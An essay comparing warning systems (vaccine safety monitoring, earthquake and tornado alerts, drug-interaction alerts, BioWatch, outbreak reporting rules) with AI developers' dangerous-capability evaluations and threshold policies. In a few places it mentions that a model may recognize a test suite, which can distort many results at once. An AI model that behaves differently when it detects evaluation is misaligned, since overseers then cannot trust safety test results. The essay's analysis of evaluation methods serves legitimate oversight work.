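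Daily monitoring produces even more false alarms. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) used simulations based on the symptoms that patients report to English doctors and helplines. One successor to Farrington's method raised no alarm on 98.1 percent of days without an outbreak. Another method raised none on 95.3 percent of those days, but typically detected outbreaks two or three days sooner. England's agency analyzes more than 12,000 series every day. If the simulated rates held for all of them, the first method would give about 230 false alarms a day and the second about 560. Staff assess the alarms and act on only some of them.

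Unreliable diagnostic tests can make false alarms more common. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) tested statistical indicators meant to show that a disease is about to take off. In simulations where no outbreak was coming, only one indicator avoided false alarms, and only when the diagnostic tests were perfect. That indicator also failed to give an alert when an outbreak was coming. For the indicator the study examined most closely, imperfect tests led to more false alarms.

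### Looking again every week

A test with a 5 percent error rate gives a false signal one time in 20 when nothing is wrong. If analysts run 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false signal is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent.

Analysts who check a new vaccine's safety data every week face a version of this problem. Each week's total includes the earlier weeks, so the checks aren't independent. Even so, 20 evenly spaced checks of accumulating data give a false signal about 25 percent of the time, five times the intended rate.

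The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US monitoring system linking vaccination records with later diagnoses, initially used the sequential probability ratio test, a method from industrial quality control. Analysts chose a level of added risk in advance, such as a doubling, and checked whether the data fitted that level better than no added risk. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, describes how the choice of level caused problems. Suppose analysts expect 100 cases and see 120. If they test for a 20 percent increase, the data favor an increase. If they test for a doubling, the data strongly favor no increase, because 120 is much closer to 100 than to 200. Two teams testing for different increases could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

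The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which uses whatever level of added risk fits the data best. If *O* is the observed number of cases and *E* the expected number, and *O* is larger, the test statistic is

LLR = *O* ln(*O*/*E*) − (*O* − *E*).

Before monitoring starts, analysts set a limit for this statistic so that a harmless vaccine has a 5 percent chance of *ever* exceeding it during the planned period. Suppose the limit is 3.5 for weekly monitoring; for a single test at the end, it would be only about 1.35. If 100 cases are expected and 120 occur, the statistic is 1.9, which would be a signal in a single test but isn't one under weekly monitoring. If 10 cases are expected, a signal takes 16 cases in a single test and 20 under weekly monitoring.

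The 5 percent is thus a total for the whole period. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* explains that analysts can also divide it explicitly, using part of it at each look according to how much of the expected data has arrived. If they use it in proportion to the data, they will have used 1.25 percentage points when a quarter of the data is in, leaving 3.75 for later looks.

The stricter limit can delay a signal. *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* applied three methods to 1,000 simulated versions of reports about pain from pelvic mesh implants. All three found the signal in every simulation, but MaxSPRT found it later than in the original data in 17 percent of them, compared with less than 2 percent for the PRR and a Bayesian method. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* had better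 results with MaxSPRT in a trial on the records of about eight million insured people. The method found the known risk for four of five drugs and gave no signal for two drugs included as harmless controls.

### Ten signals, one of them real

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which covered 9.2 million people a year, used sequential tests to monitor five vaccines, each for five to seven possible harms. In three years it raised ten signals. One held up and changed national policy, and the other nine were spurious.

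The real signal concerned a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Davis reports that young children who got it had about twice the risk of a seizure, usually from fever, as children who got the chickenpox vaccine as a separate shot on the same day (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.7). US health authorities then recommended separate shots for the first dose in young children, unless parents preferred the combined vaccine. A second monitoring network later reproduced the finding, according to the FDA's *COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (2021).

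Chance probably explains only a few of the nine spurious signals. The system monitored between 25 and 35 combinations of vaccine and harm. If each had a 5 percent chance of a false signal, chance would produce about one or two. Yih and colleagues list other causes, including imprecise background rates, poor comparison groups, and changes over time in how often a condition occurred or how doctors coded it.

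Changes in record-keeping can reverse a result. When Davis and his colleagues tested the system on old data, a newer whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the older one it replaced, although earlier trials had shown the opposite. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures over the same years. After the researchers adjusted for that trend, the newer vaccine appeared safer.

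MaxSPRT can't correct systematic error, because it protects only against false alarms that arise by chance when the data are tested repeatedly. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* adds negative controls, which are outcomes that the vaccine can't plausibly cause. If these outcomes also seem to rise after vaccination, analysts know their comparison is biased and can use the size of the rise to correct the other results.

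One real signal in ten is a tolerable record here, because the first response to each was an internal investigation.

### Many checkpoints, many dangers

An AI developer that tests four versions of a model for five dangers runs 20 tests. If each test had an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the developer would have a 64 percent chance of at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because successive versions are similar and go through the same tests. It is also unknown, because developers usually compare a score with a threshold without working out how often a harmless model would exceed it.

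A standard correction for running 20 tests is to divide the 5 percent false-alarm rate by 20, which gives each test a rate of 0.25 percent. But a test that would have caught a real danger 80 percent of the time would then catch it only 37 percent of the time. A better option for safety testing is to keep the sensitive test and repeat it on new tasks whenever it gives an alarm. If the two tests err independently, a harmless model fails both only 0.25 percent of the time, and the developer still catches 64 percent of real dangers. The errors may not be independent, however, because a model that recognizes the first test may well recognize the second.

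Evaluators also have to choose a baseline, and each of the usual ones has a weakness. An earlier model is the easiest to use because it can take the same test. But if evaluators compare each model only with the one just before it, a series of small gains may never look significant. Farrington's method has a similar problem when an old outbreak raises the baseline. Evaluators can avoid missing a series of small gains by comparing every new model with the same older one.

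For misuse, the most relevant baseline is how well people do the task without AI help. Such people are getting harder to find because search engines and office software now have AI built in. Experts provide a more stable standard, but they are scarce and expensive, and estimates of how long they need for a task can be very inaccurate.

Small samples make all these comparisons uncertain. In OpenAI's biological-threat study, the experts' gain of 0.88 points out of ten could have been due to chance. If the 50 experts formed two equal groups and their scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95 percent interval for the gain would run from about −0.2 to 2.0 points, so the study couldn't rule out either no gain or a gain of nearly 2 points. OpenAI would have needed 200 experts to halve the width of the interval.

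This matters because drug regulators and AI developers are usually trying to show opposite things. A regulator looking for a signal starts by assuming there is no effect and checks whether the data contradict that. A developer that wants to release a model needs evidence that the danger is below a certain level, so it should check whether the top of the interval is below the alert threshold. If the threshold in this example were a gain of 1 point, the right conclusion would be that the study was too small to show whether the gain was below it.

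Tests without human participants have the same problem when they include few tasks. A model that solves 20 of 40 tasks has a success rate of 50 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 35 to 65. Running the same 40 tasks ten times averages out chance variation between attempts, but the result still depends on which 40 tasks the evaluators wrote. Comparing two models task by task helps because it removes the effect of differences in task difficulty.

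Some evaluators publish such ranges, as METR did for Claude Opus 4.6. But a range based on a sample of tasks doesn't account for error from weak elicitation, just as MaxSPRT doesn't account for error from bad medical records. The model's true ability could be above the whole range, and adding more tasks would narrow the range without correcting that error.

### Counting AI incidents

Incident counts look more like the data epidemiologists use. Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (April 2026), apply epidemiological methods to the AI Incident Database, which collects incidents mostly from media reports. They adjust the counts for reporting delays, media attention and how much people use the technology. They then try to classify each type of incident into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and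 mitigated."

The number of incidents can rise while the rate falls if exposure, such as miles driven, grows faster. If self-driving cars have 10 incidents in 5 million miles one year and 20 incidents in 20 million miles the next, the count has doubled but the rate has halved. Abraham and colleagues could calculate the rate for self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them there to report their mileage. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents per month was roughly flat, while the rate per million miles fell. They conclude that the growing number of cars, rather than worsening safety, explains the incident counts. That is plausible, but the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.274), so the data are also consistent with no change in the rate.

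California also requires companies to report every collision, which allowed Abraham and colleagues to check the media-based counts. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't raise it much. The phases derived from the two sources matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with the 9.7 percent expected by chance. This is a score of 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but its dates span only 74, so these figures may need correcting. A correction is unlikely to make such weak agreement strong.

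Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that media reports overrepresent dramatic incidents and miss minor ones, that their measures of exposure are imperfect, and that different analysts might place the boundaries between phases differently. They conclude that software can't determine the phase from such data and that experts should do it with the software's help. In their own expert reading of the self-driving data, they identified important changes, such as one company's arrival in California and its later departure, but this wasn't a blind test because they had also analyzed the official collision reports.

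The deepfake analysis had no mileage or mandatory reports to use, so it estimated exposure from how many people had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. With that adjustment, the risk appeared to rise in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The result held under different model settings, but a bookmark shows only that someone was interested in a tool, not how often anyone used it.

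### Few models and no normal season

The PRR example compared one drug's reports with 100,000 others, and the Vaccine Safety Datalink had millions of patients. AI evaluators have far fewer cases to compare. The reanalysis of METR's data described earlier covered 26 models, and they were not independent because models from the same company share data and training methods. Evaluators can write more tasks, but they can't create a large group of similar models to show how much scores normally vary.

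AI capability monitoring also has no stable background rate, because each generation of models is more capable than the last. Epidemiologists had this problem during COVID-19, when the virus and the amount of testing were changing too fast for a five-year baseline. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* describes how they shortened the baseline to eight weeks and adjusted for the number of tests. A short baseline adapts quickly, but it soon absorbs a slow rise, which makes the rise harder to detect.

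A new disease may have no history. *EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated warning platform that, in such cases, has a language model judge the risk from official reports. Where there is enough data, the platform uses fixed rules. One rule gives a disease the highest of four risk levels, critical, if its latest count is in the top tenth of its history. That rule would have rated about one week in ten of any disease's past as critical. But people can at least work out that rate in advance, which they can't do for the language model's judgments.

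AI evaluators could detect a sudden jump in capability by fitting a trend to past models and flagging any new one that scores well above it. This method suits outbreaks, which are by definition more disease than usual, but it would be a poor test for a capability threshold. A model can be exactly as capable as the trend predicts and still be the first that can help a novice build a weapon.

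## False alarms and their effect on trust

At 8:06 a.m. on December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert issued a false alarm for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, when there had been no earthquake. The alert went to phones in Nevada and northern California, as far away as San Francisco, and told people to drop, cover and hold on.

2 News Nevada (2025) reported that the US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs ShakeAlert, quickly canceled the alert and posted on X that it was looking into the cause. At least one television station had already covered the supposed earthquake. ShakeAlert had sometimes alerted too many people before, but in KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’*, Robert de Groot of the USGS called this its first "through and through false alert." The system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019.

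### Five stations wrong at once

ShakeAlert's software classified a combination of false readings from five seismometers near the California-Nevada border as a magnitude 5.9 earthquake, according to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Three gave false readings because of a communications failure between Reno and ShakeAlert's processing centers. A fourth was faulty, and a fifth, in an urban area, picked up local noise.

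ShakeAlert waits for several stations to report shaking, so that one broken instrument can't set off an alert. This works well if the stations fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that each station has a one in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading at any given moment. The chance of five unrelated false readings is then one in 10^15. But if a single fault, also with a one in 1,000 chance, can disrupt three of the stations, a false alert requires only that fault and false readings from the other two. The chance rises to one in a billion, a million times higher. AI evaluators face the same problem when a model recognizes a whole suite of tests, because that can distort many results at once.

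The software also has safeguards against such signals, but the USGS says they "proved insufficient." Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab says in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) that the system should have discarded the bad data. Operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations, which guarded against a repeat but left ShakeAlert with fewer sensors there. The USGS is now changing how the software recognizes false triggers. This is a better remedy than raising the alert threshold, because even the minimum magnitude of 5.5 that McGuire and colleagues considered would have let this alert through. Waiting for more stations to confirm an earthquake would delay real alerts.

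The error soon led to a political dispute. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, linked it to the Trump administration's funding cuts and layoffs, and the Interior Department, which oversees the USGS, replied that the cause was "purely technical." Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five members of Congress from California, wrote to the USGS to ask why several stations had reported shaking, what safeguards check strange readings, how the agency was working with state and local emergency officials, and what criteria trigger an alert. In its public explanation five weeks later, the agency answered the first question in detail. It acknowledged that the safeguards had failed but didn't describe them, and it didn't address the last two questions.

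Nevada's officials don't seem to have lost confidence in the system. In June 2026, phones in northern Nevada received another surprise alert, this time for a real earthquake more than 180 miles away (Palma, 2026, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*). By September the state was planning its own ShakeAlert network (2 News Nevada, *Nevada plan aims to bring earthquake early warnings to the state*). But officials' support doesn't show whether residents would take cover at the next alert.

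### Tornado warnings and the people who ignore them

Tornadoes provide some of the best evidence on how false alarms affect trust, because about three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that turn out to be false). Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries. This is probably because people in areas with more false alarms respond less to warnings, but casualty figures can't show how people responded.

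Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by phone for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, within weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. In the researchers' model, a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher cuts the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39 percent.

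Most of these people had not noticed how common false alarms were. About 65 percent rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of the areas more than half of warnings were false. Their ratings also didn't predict whether they acted. So if false alarms do reduce sheltering, it is probably not because people keep count. Habit may make people respond less, or the counties may differ in some way that the model didn't include. Trainor and colleagues urge caution, and their survey had a response rate of only 11 percent.

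A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. In four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, the county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action. People who *believed* false alarms were common were more likely to act. However, the average ratio in the respondents' counties was about 87 percent, and roughly 30 percent of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false, so the surveys could easily have missed a difference in behavior between a county at 50 percent and one at 75.

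A moderate false-alarm effect seems more likely than none, since the casualty data don't depend on people's memories. That doesn't mean forecasters should warn less often, though they have done so. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they raised their threshold for warning while their skill stayed the same. Lim and colleagues note that since 2012 both false alarms and correct warnings have become less common, and lead times have shortened. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and lead time matter about equally for casualties, and concluded that the National Weather Service couldn't save lives simply by accepting more missed tornadoes to get fewer false alarms, or the reverse.

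### The alerts that doctors click past

Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe two drugs that may interact dangerously, but doctors override most of these warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and put the average override rate at 79.8 percent. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) analyzed 16 articles and put it at 90 percent.

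Overriding an alert is a mistake only if the alert was right, so these figures alone don't prove alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many, though people often cite them as proof. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, examined 38,409 alerts at a large Belgian teaching hospital for interactions the hospital classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88.2 percent of the alerts. Pharmacists then reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and saw no need to act on 96.8 percent of them.

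Half of all the alerts were for two blood thinners prescribed together. The software raised an alert whenever a doctor prescribed both within seven days, even when one was replacing the other. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of these alerts and found only 88 cases in which the patient was really due to get both drugs. The doctors were right to ignore nearly all of them, but the pharmacists caught the 88 exceptions, and the doctors accepted all of their recommendations.

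Overrides at other hospitals are harder to defend. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the share of drug-interaction overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 percent. Some of that range probably reflects different standards for what counts as appropriate. An override rate alone therefore can't show whether doctors are tired of alerts or good at recognizing useless ones.

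A better test of fatigue is whether the same doctors respond less as alerts accumulate. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about care such as vaccines and screening. For each extra reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given one. If that effect compounds, three extra reminders cut acceptance by about two-thirds. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

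Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for months and found no steady decline in how responsive clinicians were to them. This suggests that the number of alerts people face at once matters more than how long they have had an alarm, though six reminders is a small sample.

### Why people tolerate some false alarms

People seem fairly tolerant of earthquake alerts. According to Stogaitis, more than 1.5 million people have answered a survey that Google attaches to its Android alerts, and 85 percent called the alerts "very helpful." The respondents chose to answer, and very few can have been rating a false alert, because Android so rarely sends one. In Japan, Kazuya Nakayachi and colleagues surveyed people who had received an earthquake warning and reported in 2019 that most valued the warnings, although few had taken cover. Many had used the time to prepare themselves mentally. People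 can therefore approve of an alarm without obeying it, so satisfaction surveys can make a system look more effective than it is.

Alarm frequency probably explains much of the difference between fields. ShakeAlert issued about 170 alerts in six years across three states, and most residents would have received only a few of them. A clinician in Ancker's study could receive about 170 reminders in two weeks.

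The effort of responding also matters. Leaving town takes an afternoon, compared with seconds for getting under a desk. In Carnation, Washington, where a siren is supposed to warn of a dam failure, repeated false alarms led one resident to tell Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, even though she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision. Waiting makes more sense before an evacuation than before taking cover from an earthquake, when there is also no time to look for confirmation.

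A good explanation should also help, but the evidence for that is weaker. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, about 41 percent described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and 35 percent described one that was unjustified or even dishonest. People in the second group might respond better if they learned why forecasters had issued the warning, but the National Weather Service has no official way to tell the public that a warning was false, or why. However, people's definitions didn't predict whether they took shelter. The USGS was right to explain its mistake because people deserve to know and engineers can learn from it, whether or not the explanation makes anyone more likely to take cover.

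### BioWatch

The officials who are supposed to act on alarms can also lose trust in them. The US government set up BioWatch in 2003 to detect biological attacks in large cities. Workers normally collect the filters from its air samplers once a day, and laboratories test them for the DNA of a few dangerous pathogens. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2015 that BioWatch had produced 149 positive results through 2014, none of them linked to an attack.

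The Department of Homeland Security objected to calling these false positives, because the tests had found real genetic material from the pathogens or their close relatives, some of which live naturally in soil and animals. In Houston in October 2003, for example, filters picked up traces of the bacterium that causes tularemia, but nobody fell ill. An alert can be false even when the sensor's reading is correct, because local officials want to know whether someone has attacked the city. In 2012 the Los Angeles Times reported that state and local health officials had never ordered an evacuation or handed out emergency medicines because of a BioWatch result.

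Those officials were probably making a sensible calculation. The system produced about 12 positives a year. If a real attack happened once in 50 years and BioWatch always detected it, only about one positive in 600 would be real. Under the cost rule, a positive result alone would justify an action only if, in a real attack, the action would prevent damage of at least 600 times its cost. Evacuating a city would rarely meet that standard, but testing more filters and calling hospitals easily could. Officials looked for other evidence after a positive, and each harmless result gave them more reason to wait for it.

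But waiting uses up the warning time the system was built to provide. BioWatch could already take up to 36 hours to detect a pathogen after its release, and the department had canceled a faster, automated version in 2014. A city that waits for patients to appear after a positive result gains little from the sensors. The auditors found that the department lacked reliable information about which attacks BioWatch could detect, so officials also couldn't treat the lack of an alarm as reliable evidence that there had been no attack.

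### When a danger cannot be ruled out

Anthropic raised a precautionary alarm on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These included stronger protection against theft of the model and filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the capability threshold that required these safeguards, but could not rule it out. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. In one trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

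Anthropic's alarm about Opus 4 was precautionary. It would be unfair to call it false even if the model turned out to be harmless, because Anthropic reported that it was uncertain, which was true, unlike ShakeAlert's report of an earthquake that hadn't happened. If a company raises a precautionary alarm whenever it sees a 10 percent chance that a model has passed the danger threshold, about nine out of ten alarms will concern models that had not passed it, even though the company judged the odds correctly each time.

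A statement like "we cannot rule it out" is weak because almost nothing can prove it wrong. A company could instead give a rough probability and say what result would lead it to withdraw the alarm. Outsiders could then check whether about one in ten of the warnings it rated at 10 percent turned out to be right, although this would take many warnings and a reliable way to judge each one.

The precaution became routine for Anthropic's later models. Over the next six months, the company also released Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 under ASL-3. It released only Haiku 4.5, a small model, under the older, weaker standard. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial had given ambiguous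 results, and stronger models tend to come out before such a trial is finished.

An alarm that every strong new model sets off may still be correct. If a river stays above the alert line all winter, a town doesn't need the same warning every morning. It can leave its sandbags in place and watch for a higher level. Similarly, Anthropic can keep its safeguards running without deciding each time whether they are necessary. But the alarm no longer distinguishes one strong model from the next, so evaluators need a second, higher threshold.

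Keeping the safeguards on is practical because they inconvenience most users only a little. Anthropic reported that an early research version of its filters raised the computing needed to run a model by 23.7 percent and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. An alarm that delayed every release by six months would be much harder to leave on, and staff would have a strong incentive to find reasons to dismiss the latest warning.

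### Moving the threshold after the alert

Google may respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold, provided the risks remain acceptable and the model's capabilities "remain distant" from the critical level. Staff assess both conditions, with internal and external experts "as needed."

A warning system needs some rule like this for correcting its thresholds. An evaluation may be easier than the dangerous task it represents, much as BioWatch's tests picked up harmless relatives of the pathogens. If Google could never correct the threshold, every later model would set off the same uninformative alert, and staff would probably learn to ignore it. But raising the threshold also removes an inconvenient alert at a time when the company may want to release the model.

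The buffer calculation gives one way to tell the difference. In the earlier example, the danger began at a time horizon of 100 hours, and covering eight months of testing, assessment and preparation put the alert threshold at 21. Suppose a model reaches 25 hours and sets off the alert. A higher threshold is justified only if one of the numbers behind it has changed:

| What staff learn after the alert | Justified alert threshold |
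|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the estimates | 21 hours |
| The danger begins at 150 hours instead of 100 | 32 hours |
| Ability doubles every 5 months instead of 3.6 | 33 hours |
| The safeguards are already in place | 46 hours |

If staff raised the threshold to 40 hours without learning anything new, the buffer would cover less than five months of progress, although the company would still need eight. The model may well be distant from the danger at 25 hours, so Google's second condition could be met. But a model that is distant from a danger today can still reach it before the company has had time to prepare.

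A model's failure on a harder test is a good reason to raise the threshold, especially if evaluators chose the test and the passing score before seeing the result. Reinterpreting the test that set off the alert is a weaker reason, because people can nearly always find something wrong with a test after an unwelcome result. It would also be reassuring if the same staff sometimes lowered thresholds, and a bad sign if they only ever raised them while models improved faster than expected.

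Outsiders currently can't make most of these checks. The framework doesn't give numbers for the alert thresholds or require Google to publish changes to them. Its disclosure provision covers models that have reached a critical level and pose an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, and even then Google only "aims" to inform the appropriate authorities. Alert thresholds change well before that point. Tornado forecasters also raised their threshold, but researchers could see the downsides because the statistics on false alarms, missed tornadoes and lead times are public. Google could publish the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change without describing the dangerous tasks in its tests.

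### The suspicion that warnings are marketing

Some critics think AI companies' warnings serve the companies themselves. Saying that a model may be dangerous implies that it is powerful, which can attract customers and investors. It may also encourage regulation that only large companies can afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering."

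The critics also have an old example in GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI withheld in February 2019 because of concerns about misuse. Some researchers dismissed this as a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Many people remember the delay as a false alarm, though it was not exactly one, because OpenAI had presented it as a precaution and an experiment in responsible release.

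The companies' defenders reply that a company that reports a danger has to pay for safeguards, may have to delay a product, and gives regulators and litigants something to use against it. A company interested only in profit would often do better to keep quiet. Having an interest in a claim also doesn't make it false. Drug companies report harms from their own products, and regulators don't dismiss those reports just because a company sent them.

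The reply is stronger for some warnings than for others. Anthropic announced ASL-3 on the day it launched Opus 4, so it could give the warning and sell the model at the same time, though it had to pay for the safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its internal work when it warned about Astra, which is harder to explain as advertising. But a company could still gain from a warning that required sacrifices if it brought favorable regulation, so the sacrifices alone can't show whether the warning is sincere. Outside experts who can see the test results can judge whether the evidence supports the warning without guessing at the company's motives.

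## Who must report a signal, and to whom

A warning depends on people reporting what the sensors found, and they sometimes have good reason to keep quiet. Earthquake warning mostly avoids this problem. Public agencies run most seismic networks, software sends the alerts within seconds, and a correct alert does the agency almost no harm. The USGS was criticized for its false alert in December 2025, but nobody blames it for real earthquakes. Google is a private company, but it doesn't cause the earthquakes that its phones detect.

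In the other fields, a true report can be expensive for whoever makes it.

| | Who usually holds the evidence | Who must report to whom | Time limit | What a true report can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Public agencies | Nobody, because alerts are automatic | Seconds | Almost nothing |
| Outbreaks | National health agencies | Governments to WHO | 24 hours after assessment | Travel bans, lost trade |
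| Medicines | Manufacturers | Manufacturers to drug regulators | 15 days | Lost sales, lawsuits |
| AI incidents | Developers | Developers to state or EU officials | 1 to 15 days | Lawsuits, lost customers |
| AI capabilities near a threshold | Developers | No general duty to report promptly | None | Delayed releases, stricter rules |

Suppose that reporting a danger costs the reporter *c* and brings it benefits, such as outside help, worth *b*. If it stays silent, there is a probability *q* that somebody finds out anyway, and discovery then costs it *F* in penalties and lost trust. A reporter that considers only its own interests will report when

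*c* < *b* + *qF*.

Rules can therefore make reporting cheaper or more useful, or make silence riskier. The rules for outbreaks try to do all of these.

### Four questions and 24 hours

Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all the world's governments, a country must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, officials use four questions in Annex 2 of the regulations:

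1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO. For example, a cluster of pneumonia with no known cause is unusual, and it may well spread internationally if one of the patients has just returned from abroad. The government must then report it even if nobody has died. Under WHO's text, the impact can be serious even with few or no human cases, so the duty can apply before much harm has occurred.

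The government has 24 hours to notify WHO after it assesses the event. It should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, according to the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which sets out recent amendments to the regulations. A report that reaches the national agency on Monday morning should reach WHO by Thursday morning. Neither limit covers the days or weeks before a local doctor notices anything.

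The amendments also strengthened the rule for events that don't meet the test, or that officials know too little about to answer the questions. Governments "should" now keep WHO advised of these events, whereas the earlier wording was that they "may." WHO (2024) set September 19, 2026 as the date the amendments would take effect for the last group of countries, except any that rejected them.

Several provisions encourage governments to report. WHO generally can't share a government's notification with other countries until it has declared an emergency or certain other conditions apply, so reporting is less risky. WHO can also offer to help investigate. If the government refuses and the risk is large enough, WHO should tell other countries what it knows. Governments must also report events they learn about outside their borders, as the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005*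 guidance explains, so if a country doesn't report an event, its neighbors still may.

Officials seem to like these rules more than they use them. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey answered by 133 of the national offices that communicate with WHO. Of those that answered the question, 89 percent considered the 24-hour limit reasonable, but 40 percent needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify. Britain's office, for instance, needs sign-off from the health ministry. Eighteen percent worried that contacting WHO early could lead to needless trade or travel restrictions, and 28 percent that it could attract needless media attention. The respondents were probably among the regulations' strongest supporters, so the ministers above them may have worried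 more.

Another study at the time found that countries notified WHO of few events. Anema and colleagues suggest that the vagueness of the four questions reduced reporting by giving officials more room to decide that they didn't have to report. The drafters had kept the questions vague to cover more events, and many people had expected this to produce too many reports.

### What South Africa's report cost it

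South Africa notified WHO of a new coronavirus variant on November 24, 2021, according to *Genetic diversity and spread dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 variants present in African populations*. The earliest known South African sample of the variant dates from November 8. WHO classed it as a variant of concern on November 26 and named it Omicron, according to *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa*.

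Britain was the first country to ban flights from southern Africa, and many others followed. Some bans began less than a day after South Africa confirmed the Omicron variant, according to BusinessLIVE's *SA wants countries to reconsider travel bans over Omicron variant* (2021). South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing" in *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021). It added that other countries had found new variants in people with no recent links to southern Africa, and that the reaction to those countries had been very different. Gavin, in *Omicron Travel Bans Will Hinder U.S. Africa Policy*, described the restrictions as a brutal blow to the region's economies.

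The bans didn't keep Omicron out. By the time Britain lifted its ban on December 15, Omicron was already the dominant variant there, according to the journal article *Omicron*. The bans may still have slowed its spread. If a ban stopped nine in ten infected travelers and cases doubled every two to three days, as they did in Botswana, the ban would delay the epidemic by about 7 to 10 days. A country could use those days to give out vaccine boosters, but its ban would harm the country that had raised the alarm.

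The regulations are supposed to limit this. Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Updated* (2026) lists a duty to restrict travel and trade no more than necessary. Governments that go further and significantly interfere with travel must inform WHO within 48 hours. But WHO can't fine a government that ignores these duties, so a country deciding whether to report can't rely on other governments to follow them.

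WHO officials warned that travel bans could deter countries from reporting future variants, according to The Washington Times (2021). That is plausible but hard to prove, because governments that decide not to report seldom record the decision. South Africa's case shows that the deterrent doesn't always work. South Africa also had little to gain from staying silent, because scientists had found the same variant in samples from Botswana. A country with the only good laboratory in its region has a smaller *q* and more reason to delay reporting.

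### A drug company and its own data

A drug company usually has more to lose from a report than a government does, because the report concerns a product it sells. US rules therefore leave it little choice about individual cases. A company must tell the FDA within 15 calendar days of learning of a suspected reaction that is serious and unexpected (not already listed on the drug's label). If a doctor or patient sent in the case, the company must report it even if it doesn't believe its drug was to blame. Doctors and patients may report to the FDA but don't have to, which is one reason so many reactions go unreported.

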